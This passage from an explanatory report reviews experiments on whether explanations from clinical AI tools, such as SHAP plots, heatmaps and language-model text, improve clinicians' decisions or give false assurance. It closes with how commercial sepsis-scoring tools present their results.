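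An earlier experiment also found that an explanation made advice more persuasive. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, analysed answers from 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read two patients' histories and estimated each patient's chance of having a heart attack soon, before and after the AI predicted one. For one of the patients, the display also highlighted the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and summarised them in words.

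The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). At least half of the participants therefore didn't change their estimate when they saw the prediction alone. With the explanation, someone who started at 50% would typically have moved to about 65%. Many participants were nevertheless dissatisfied with the explanation, and neither their confidence nor their stated trust changed significantly.

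Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients for whom the AI was right, so any shift towards the AI's answer counted in the explanation's favour. They also treated the AI's "yes" as an estimate of 100%, although a well-calibrated estimate for such a patient might have been 70%. One doctor wanted the AI to give a number, since participants had to give one.

Nagendran and colleagues tested a larger group, 86 intensive-care doctors, and got a different result. After four practice cases, each doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 12 patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some of these patients in each version of the test. The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

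| What doctors saw besides the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.002 |
| AI's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.007 |

The AI's suggestion changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation didn't change it further. The vasopressor results were similar, with an average shift of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show how much closer doctors came to the AI's dose. In a separate comparison, the explanation didn't significantly increase agreement with the AI either.

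The explanation may have been the problem. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This helps to explain why the AI chose the group, but not why the dose suits it. Some doctors also said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The result is therefore weak evidence against SHAP plots of a risk score, which at least explain the score clinicians see.

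### Whether the decisions were better

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a test in which the right answers were known. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images first without AI, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images.

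The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate and 14.3 days with the estimate and explanation. The improvement from the estimate was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the explanation wasn't. Adding the explanation reduced six people's errors, by up to 7.1 days, and increased four people's, by up to 4.6 days. Its true average effect could be anything from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the test was too small to show that the explanation is useless.

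Reliance changed little too. With the explanation, the average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither difference was significant. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5 (p = 0.014), but everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may explain some of the rise.

Spitzer and colleagues report the clearest gain in accuracy, from the experiment described earlier in which 101 radiologists each judged 20 cases and GPT-4 wrote the advice. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, which was significant, and by 7.2 points over a plain diagnosis (p = 0.040). The gains over no AI from a plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and from a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not significant.

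Spitzer and colleagues attribute this gain to radiologists' being able to check the reasoning and catch errors. Their own data on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI give little support for that:

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
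| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the reasoning were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those shown the list, but no less likely than those shown the diagnosis alone. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained a mistake. If they were checking each step, a mistake should have made them more hesitant, unless they already knew the answer from the scan.

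Part of the gain probably comes from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when asked to reason step by step and on 75% when asked for a plain diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. That one case could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The first analysis adjusted for whether the AI was right, and reasoning still did significantly better than the plain diagnosis. The second kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, reasoning had no significant advantage, and the list did slightly better (95.8% correct against 94.0%). They also left less room for improvement, so the second analysis doesn't rule out a benefit. A better test would give everyone the same diagnosis and vary only the explanation.

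*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a tool that hospitals already use for kidney patients on dialysis and for pregnancies with more than one baby. It shows a graph of the patient's risk over time, a list of the most important factors, a comparison with other patients and advice written by a language model. The 16 participants, mostly doctors and nurses but also two medical students and an intern, each judged five patients with AICare and five without. The order varied between participants, and AICare's prediction was wrong for some patients.

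With AICare, participants reported a lower mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence (p = 0.018), but they were about as accurate as without it. The experiment compared only 80 decisions with AICare and 80 without. If clinicians were right about 70% of the time, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 14 percentage points, so a real benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

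A lower workload is useful in itself if decisions don't get worse, but more confidence without more accuracy is less clearly a benefit. Because nobody used the AICare predictions without the graphs and text, the study can't show which part of the tool lowered the workload.

Wysocki and colleagues also measured whether clinicians made the right decisions when using a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its explanation combined SHAP bars with a chart showing where the patient fell among past patients. When the tool was right, clinicians made the right decision almost 90% of the time. In two of the ten cases, it wrongly recommended sending the patient home because it didn't account for emergencies caused by cancer treatment. One of these recommendations came with an explanation and the other didn't. Of the 23 clinicians, 11 followed the one with an explanation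 and 15 followed the one without. The difference is only four people, and it may reflect which patient looked more ill rather than any effect of the explanation.

Wysocki and colleagues' timings are more informative. With the explanation, clinicians took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed with the tool and 84 seconds when they disagreed. Without it, the times were 48 and 61 seconds. The drop from 48 to 38 seconds was statistically significant but could come from practice, since the explained cases always came second. The researchers see the longer time for disagreement as a sign that explanations reduce automation bias, but the rise from 61 to 84 seconds was not significant, and taking longer does not necessarily lead clinicians to the right decision.

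### What clinicians' own ratings can show

Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues checked whether the answers could replace such tests. After the experiment, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and the ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor had followed the explained advice.

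In the fetal-age experiment, by contrast, participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose errors had shrunk, with a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Nagendran and colleagues compared ratings with influence, while the fetal-age experiment compared them with accuracy. With ten participants, though, a couple of people could change the correlation considerably. The person whose errors grew most still said it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimate.

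Clinicians' preferences before a test are also a poor guide to what will help them. In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, 87% of participants wanted to know which inputs had contributed to a recommendation. Seeing those inputs didn't significantly change their satisfaction, trust or understanding. About a quarter said the tool with the explanation was more helpful for making safe decisions, and the same number said it was less helpful.

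Ratings can still reveal problems. In the fetal-age experiment, participants' agreement that they would be comfortable using such AI in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 by the end. One participant stopped looking at the AI's predictions because they found the explanations so off-putting, a reason that an accuracy score wouldn't have shown.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors who received safe and unsafe AI advice. Eye tracking can show whether a doctor looked at an explanation, which a questionnaire can't reliably establish, but a doctor may look at an explanation without using it.

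### How many evaluations exist

Gambetti and colleagues found 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations from clinical decision-support systems. More than 80% of the studies tested methods that explain a model after it has been trained, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. The studies usually had fewer than 25 clinicians, which may be enough to find a confusing label but is rarely enough to detect a modest change in the share of correct decisions.

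Gambetti and colleagues conclude that explanations generally improve clinicians' trust. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of staff opinions, concludes that hospital professionals see such systems as useful for making decisions and working in teams. These reviews give good reasons to expect that staff would accept a well-designed display, but they don't show that patients would get better treatment, because accuracy doesn't consistently improve in experiments when trust or confidence rises.

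Some evaluations are little more than a short questionnaire. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven statements, with average scores from 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5. As the paper states, these ratings aren't evidence of clinical benefit. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other methods, but only two of its ten clinicians took part in the think-aloud sessions. Studies like these help a team choose what to test next.

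### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations work, but they asked clinicians to do different things and counted different outcomes as success.

| Study | Decision | Was any advice wrong? | Was the explanation tested separately? | Was accuracy measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Blood order before surgery | Not stated in the abstract | Yes | Not among the outcomes in the abstract |
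| Panigutti and colleagues | Chance of a heart attack | No | Yes | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Fluid and vasopressor doses | No agreed right dose | Yes | No |
| Wysocki and colleagues | Admit or send home | Yes, 2 cases in 10 | Yes, but on different patients | Yes |
| *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* | Age of a fetus | Yes, by 9.4 days on average | Yes | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis from a scan | Yes, 4 to 7 cases in 20 | Yes, but the advice also varied | Yes |
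| Zhu and colleagues | Risk of death or early birth | Yes, some cases | No | Yes |

The task determines what an explanation can add. A radiologist can compare a sentence about a scan with the scan itself. An intensive-care doctor who reads that a patient's heart rate is typical for group 412 has nothing useful to check. The sepsis plot falls between these cases. A nurse can check that the lactate is 4.1, but needs the rest of the record to judge whether it points to sepsis.

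Clinicians' expertise also affects the results, but not in a consistent direction. In the heart-attack experiment, the prediction alone had more influence on people who were less familiar with the task. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and following the AI, while senior doctors in the blood-ordering experiment responded more to explanations than to a result alone. Inexperienced people may follow advice with or without an explanation, while experts may want a reason before they change their decision. That would fit the blood-ordering results, but these experiments weren't designed to test it. The sonographers are a special case because they normally work out a fetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

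How an explanation can help also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician. In the fetal-age experiment, the AI's average error was 9.4 days and the clinicians' was 23.5, so the clinicians could improve greatly just by following the AI. An explanation could then help most by persuading them to follow it more often. When clinicians and the AI are about equally accurate, an explanation has to help clinicians work out who is right in each case, which is harder.

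The AI's accuracy can determine whether an explanation improves or worsens decisions overall. In an invented example, the SHAP plot makes clinicians more inclined to follow the sepsis tool. When the advice is right, the share of right decisions rises from 85% to 90%. When the advice is wrong, it falls from 50% to 35%. If the advice is right for 90% of patients, the plot raises the overall share of right decisions from 81.5% to 84.5%. If the advice is right for only 60%, the plot lowers it from 71% to 68%. The two effects cancel out at 75%. Two hospitals could therefore test the same plot on equally skilled staff and reach opposite conclusions because the model is more accurate in one of them.

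Finally, whether an experiment succeeds can depend on which outcome it measures. Panigutti and colleagues found a large effect on the weight of advice but none on stated trust. Zhu and colleagues found improvements in workload and confidence but not in accuracy. A team that measures ten outcomes has a good chance of finding one that improves, so it should name the main outcome before the test begins. For the sepsis display, the main outcome could be the share of patients for whom staff choose the same action as the expert panel, calculated separately for right and wrong advice.

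## How explanations give false assurance, and what reduces it

The example patient's 35% score is misleading if repeated salbutamol explains the lactate of 4.1 and asthma explains the fast breathing. The SHAP plot looks just as convincing in that case, and it can make staff more confident in the score. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this does harm, partly because their participants ranged from members of the public to specialist radiologists.

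### How a plot raises confidence

A SHAP plot looks as orderly for a wrong prediction as for a right one, so anyone who expects errors to look untidy will be falsely reassured. SHAP divides up whatever output the model produces, and the bars always lead from the baseline to the score. Suppose the laboratory reported a lactate of 1.4, which is close to the ward average, but somebody typed 4.1. The model would have given a risk of roughly 12% with the correct value, but it gives 35% with the mistyped one. The plot shows the same long lactate bar as it would if the lactate really were 4.1. A poorly calibrated model can also produce the same bars as a well-calibrated one.

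An explanation can look like proof when it shows familiar features. Nurses learn to look for high lactate and fast breathing in sepsis, so a plot with those two bars seems to confirm the diagnosis, even though the nurse already had both results. If the nurse had already estimated the risk at 35% from the patient's measurements, a model that reaches 35% from the same measurements adds no new evidence. A nurse who treated it as a second opinion would count the evidence twice. Adding the plot's +1.8 in log-odds a second time would raise the nurse's estimate from 35% to 77%.

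Clinicians may also look for the bar that fits their first impression. A doctor who suspects sepsis will notice the lactate bar, while one who suspects asthma may notice that the blood pressure is normal and its bar points down. Both can feel that the same plot shows the model agreeing with them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* warns that AI may encourage radiologists to confirm a suggested diagnosis and overlook alternatives, but notes that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited for some of the biases it lists. Rahman and colleagues' interviews offer indirect support, since most of the clinicians they interviewed trusted explanations that agreed with their own thinking.

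An explanation can persuade clinicians just by being there. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions without telling the clinicians, so that each explanation gave false reasons for the AI's insulin dose. A hospital could do the same with past sepsis patients, for example by moving the long bar in a SHAP plot from lactate to blood pressure. If staff followed the score as readily as they did with the correct plot, something other than the plot's content would be persuading them.

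*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports an example of false assurance among radiology residents, who are doctors in training. After seeing an AI's output, they reassessed mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Residents who changed the category gave mixed reasons, and in some cases the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests that this may be "passive reassurance", because nothing in the image had prompted the change.

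A clinician who reads the case correctly may still act on a misleading AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents saw misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. On the ward, a doctor might likewise decide that salbutamol explains the lactate and still order antibiotics because the screen shows 35%.

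### Skin images read by lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether explanations make people follow wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Each participant saw one of four kinds of support:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence;
- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- similar images that had the same diagnosis as the prediction;
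- a written explanation from a large language model.

In half of the experimental conditions, participants were asked to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the other half, they saw the suggestion first and were asked to reconsider after it was hidden.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how much AI support changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

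| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures as the journal version for the written explanation, and the same 14.6-point loss for the prediction alone. The extra harm from the written explanation was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

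On average, lay people still did best with the text, because the AI was usually right. By these figures, they would be more accurate overall with the text than with the bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Below about 61%, they would do better without AI. But these averages count a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a harmless mole as equally bad. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

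The quality of the text seems to have mattered less than it should have. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from low-quality text than from low-quality heatmaps or similar images. Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The text rarely described a feature that wasn't there. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as not matching. Such a mole can be lopsided, so someone who checked the picture could find the feature and become surer of the wrong diagnosis. The salbutamol patient's lactate bar can mislead in the same way.

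In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a form of skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases.

According to DHInsights, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. The difference was not significant, and the preprint's margin of error runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation. This is some reason to leave the explanation out, but not enough to conclude that it makes physicians less accurate.

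When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of support. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. They may have, but accuracy is a poor test of resistance here. The physicians started at 11.5%, so their accuracy had little room to fall, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from their own wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one from the AI. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer would show whether they resisted it.

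The physicians also resisted correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases, far below the AI's own accuracy. Their three diagnoses included the correct one about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. This looks more like general caution than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to see whether experience explains the difference. They called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians after adjustment for other differences, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 13.0. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinical experience as a firewall, and the comparison supports a modest version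 of that claim.

The measure of deference can also label physicians deferential when they ignored the AI. A physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. Weak performers are especially likely to get the label by chance, which makes it hard to interpret another of the study's findings, that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but the definition would produce some of the same pattern by itself.

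Physicians who saw written explanations were better at knowing when they were right, although they weren't right more often. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The improvement held when the AI was wrong. Judging by the reported p-value, the figure of 0.49 comes from only about 26 physicians, so the result needs repeating. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

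### Heatmaps and biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians more like those on the example patient's ward. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings and blood results, and saw their chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

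Participants judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
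| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps should have revealed which models were biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, although bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A developer would have recognised the fault at once, but the clinicians may have assumed that the model had detected something they had missed, or they may have looked only at the lungs.

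When the model was biased, clinicians' accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them, but the true effect could be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, though even a 7-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

A later experiment found a clear benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding in half of these cases, and in the rest they decided first and could then revise.

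| When the radiologists saw the wrong advice | Errors towards it, no heatmap | Errors towards it, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before their own decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After their own decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. This is the best evidence that explanations can be a safeguard, and it contradicts the idea that every explanation makes errors more persuasive. The least experienced readers improved most, with their rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first.

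The study's design could have exaggerated the benefit. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third reading, after seeing the images twice and getting more practice with the AI. The gap of at least a month between readings limited what they could remember but didn't undo the practice. The errors may also have been unusually easy to catch. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, one could highlight a suspicious lump next to a recommendation that the researchers had lowered by hand. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap would usually fit that mistake.

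The two studies also tested different skills. A breast radiologist can compare a heatmap with tissue they examine every day, whereas the hospital clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were not imaging specialists. A ward nurse with a SHAP plot is less able than either group to catch an error, because the plot shows none of the evidence against the salbutamol patient's score.

Specialist experience doesn't guarantee safety, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If the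 sepsis tool's first ten alerts on a ward happen to be correct, staff may likewise stop checking before the first wrong one arrives.

These studies had mixed results, and most other research doesn't help to resolve them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. A developer who cited the review's trust figures as evidence of safety would be making the same mistake as a clinician who trusts a prediction because its plot looks plausible.

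### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of single cases don't justify the trust people place in them. (Ghassemi later worked on the dermatology experiments.) They say current methods may help describe how a model behaves across many patients, but an explanation for one patient is often unreliable or superficial and leaves the clinician to work out why the marked input should matter. They want trust to come from thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients whose outcomes are known, including patients from other hospitals. They still consider explanations useful for developers looking for faults and auditors examining a model as a whole.

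Doctors already trust drugs in this way. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Patients cared whether it worked and how often it did harm. On this view, a nurse learns more about the sepsis score from the hospital's silent run than from the bars, because the run compares the score with what happened to patients. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, reaches a similar conclusion for skin cancer and warns against treating explanations as proof that a model is clinically reliable.

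The dermatology research also shows how much depends on the model's accuracy. With a fairly accurate AI, the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin narrowed. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Groh and colleagues, in which the gap also narrowed when the AI was right 84% of the time but widened when it was right only 47% of the time. Testing would have shown a hospital that the less accurate AI performed poorly, but its explanations might still have looked sensible.

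One objection to relying on validation is that it measures how a score performs across groups of patients. A score can be right on average but far too high for patients on repeated salbutamol, which can raise lactate. No validation study can reveal this error if the hospital hasn't recorded the drug, but a doctor at the bedside who sees that the score depends on lactate can discount the score.

This objection is right about validation, but something much simpler than a SHAP plot would meet the need it raises. The doctor needs to know which inputs the model uses and what it leaves out, and a fixed line can say this: "Uses lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure. Does not account for drugs or asthma." Because the line is the same for every patient, doctors are unlikely to mistake it for evidence about a particular one. A SHAP plot also shows how much each input contributed, which is more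 useful when a model has dozens of inputs and the doctor can't guess which ones mattered.

Explanations can also reveal faults that ordinary testing misses, such as the reliance on patients' identification numbers described earlier. This is consistent with Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's position, because finding such faults is a job for developers or auditors. Leaving it to clinicians is risky: in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were shown evidence of the models' bias and still became less accurate.

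Others would rather replace the opaque model with one simple enough to read directly, such as a score that adds two points for a high lactate and one for fast breathing. This removes any doubt about faithfulness, but the score can still give false assurance, because the salbutamol patient would get three points for the same misleading reasons and every point would look justified.

Explanations do sometimes help people decide, as they did for Pesapane's radiologists. The follow-up study by Chanda and colleagues also found that explanations made dermatologists slightly more accurate. These results are a good reason not to reject explanations altogether. But the researchers established the benefit by testing clinicians with the display, which is a form of validation. A hospital can run the same kind of test and count an explanation as a safeguard only if its own staff catch more wrong predictions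 with it than without it.

Validating only the model is not enough, because its accuracy doesn't show what staff do when it is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were right for 38 of 50 mammograms, but the readers' accuracy fell sharply on the other 12.

### Asking for a judgement first

Researchers often recommend that clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. The results of Xu and colleagues support this order less clearly than their preprint suggests. They call the results "clear evidence", and their abstract says that showing the AI's judgement first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. But once participants had made both decisions, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders, for either lay people or physicians. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the AI-first order increased the share who were deferential by 19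 percentage points, but that share comes from the flawed measure described above.

In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often after making their own decision (33.9%) as when the advice came first (36.1%). The comparison is imperfect because the 33.9% counts only correct decisions that radiologists then changed to wrong ones, while the 36.1% may include errors they would have made anyway. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that deciding first protects people from wrong advice when they can revise their decision.

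The order also has practical limits. Once an alert has fired for the example patient, the nurse knows that the model has flagged a high risk and can no longer make an independent judgement. This is easier on a morning round, where the doctor can write down "probably asthma" before opening the sepsis score. Writing down the first impression also lets the hospital check later whether people who changed their minds were right to do so.

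### Warnings and prompts

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested a simpler remedy. In three experiments, participants classified tissue samples from imaginary patients with the help of a biased AI. The first experiment examined whether the way researchers described the AI, for instance by emphasising how often it was wrong, affected how participants interpreted that information. The researchers concluded that warnings reduce how much people adopt the AI's bias. They invented the syndromes so that participants would have no prior knowledge of them, which makes the warning's effect easier to isolate. Clinicians, however, do have prior knowledge, and they would see the warning many times a day.

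A nurse also can't tell from a general warning which score to doubt. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, knowing the AI's overall accuracy hardly helped.

Warnings about unusual patients are more specific. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to beat people when a skin disease had subtle signs, while people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A warning on atypical cases would therefore direct clinicians' attention to where it is most useful. But software can only recognise a patient as unusual from the data it has. A lactate of 4.1 with a respiratory rate of 28 is not unusual in patients with sepsis, so a program that compared the example patient with the training data would probably not give a warning.

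A simple rule based on the drug chart would work better here, with a message such as "Repeated salbutamol today: can raise lactate". A few patients on salbutamol will still have sepsis, as 3 of the 60 in the silent run did, so the message should prompt staff to look for another sign of infection, not suggest dismissing the alert.

A prompt to seek contrary evidence could help where no rule exists. The screen might show the question "What else could explain this lactate?" before a doctor orders treatment. Zewe reports a similar proposal from the dermatology researchers, in which the AI would respond to the clinician's own hypothesis by pointing out other conditions to consider. Either approach would counter the habit of looking for the bar that fits, and the lactate question also directs attention to information outside the plot. None of the experiments above tested such a prompt, and staff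 on a busy ward might soon answer it without thinking. It could also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, because someone who looks hard enough can find a harmless explanation for almost any abnormal result. A hospital that tries the prompt should count missed cases of sepsis as well as unnecessary treatments.

### Showing less

The simplest way to stop a plot from giving false assurance is to leave it out. Physicians in the dermatology study had the highest average accuracy when they saw only a prediction and its confidence, and wrong advice harmed lay people's performance least with that display. The breast cancer clinicians tested by Rezaeian and colleagues also did best with the simplest display, although they saw it first. But the hospital clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues were slightly more accurate with heatmaps, whether or not the model was biased, and the radiologists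 in Pesapane's study were much better at resisting errors. The evidence gives some reason to hide the plot until someone asks for it, but not yet enough to ban it.

For the sepsis tool, the hospital could put the fixed line about the information the model lacks on the first screen and hide the bars until a doctor opens them. This would keep the plot from reassuring people who only glance at it, but they might also miss a warning when the bars look absurd.

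The hospital could also show fewer predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, who made treatment decisions with no AI, with every AI prediction, or with some of the predictions likely to do harm withheld. Withholding reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, then added some errors to make the selection more realistic. A hospital doesn't know the diagnosis in advance, so it would have to use some other sign, such as missing data, and might choose worse.

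For sepsis, the extra false negatives are serious because delayed treatment can be fatal. They might occur because clinicians take a missing prediction as reassurance, in which case the message "No score: blood count missing" could help. They might also occur because the withheld predictions, even when wrong, would have prompted a second look at the patient. The message wouldn't replace that prompt, so the hospital would need another one, such as a fixed time for the next check.

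## Putting the display into use

Hospitals already use screens much like the one for the example patient. The manufacturers' documents and the rules manufacturers must follow show which problems a hospital still has to solve itself.

### What hospital tools show

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of its decision on Prenosis's sepsis tool. A doctor orders the score like a blood test when staff already suspect that an adult has sepsis. The software uses up to 22 inputs and returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. It also uses SHAP values to list the inputs that raised or lowered the risk, with each input's value and the time staff collected it.

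The sample screen shows a score of 92. The inputs that raised it include a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, while those that lowered it include a white cell count of 11.5, slightly above the usual range. This slightly high count probably lowered the score because of the baseline, which is the average score in the training data. Everyone in those data had a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, so the screen compares the patient with other people suspected of sepsis, whose white cell counts are often higher.

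Ten of the inputs, including lactate, are optional, and the software estimates any that are missing. The example patient could therefore get a score without a lactate result, and the screen would list lactate as unavailable. If any of the 12 required inputs is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result" and lists the missing tests.

The software estimates SHAP values from 100 random rounds, always with the same random seed. A fixed seed gives the same patient the same values every time, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

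The developers calibrated the score, but the instructions warn staff not to read a score of 20 as a 20% chance of sepsis. The table compares the wording for each category with results from the validation study. The last column excludes patients whose sepsis began before the result was ready.

| Category (score) | Wording | Sepsis within 24 hours | Sepsis that began after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
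| Low (0–12.2) | Sepsis unlikely | 7 of 232 (3%) | 5 of 230 (2%) |
| Medium (12.2–30.6) | Sepsis possible | 20 of 157 (13%) | 8 of 145 (6%) |
| High (30.6–87.2) | Sepsis likely | 101 of 276 (37%) | 29 of 204 (14%) |
| Very high (87.2–100) | Sepsis very likely | 23 of 33 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Most patients in the "sepsis likely" group did not have sepsis. For a doctor who wants a warning before sepsis starts, the label meant a risk of about one in seven. Showing the counts beside the label would prevent this misunderstanding.

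Epic's sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes without an order, so it also covers patients nobody suspects of having sepsis. Its 0–100 score isn't a percentage either, and staff training for both products should start by explaining this.

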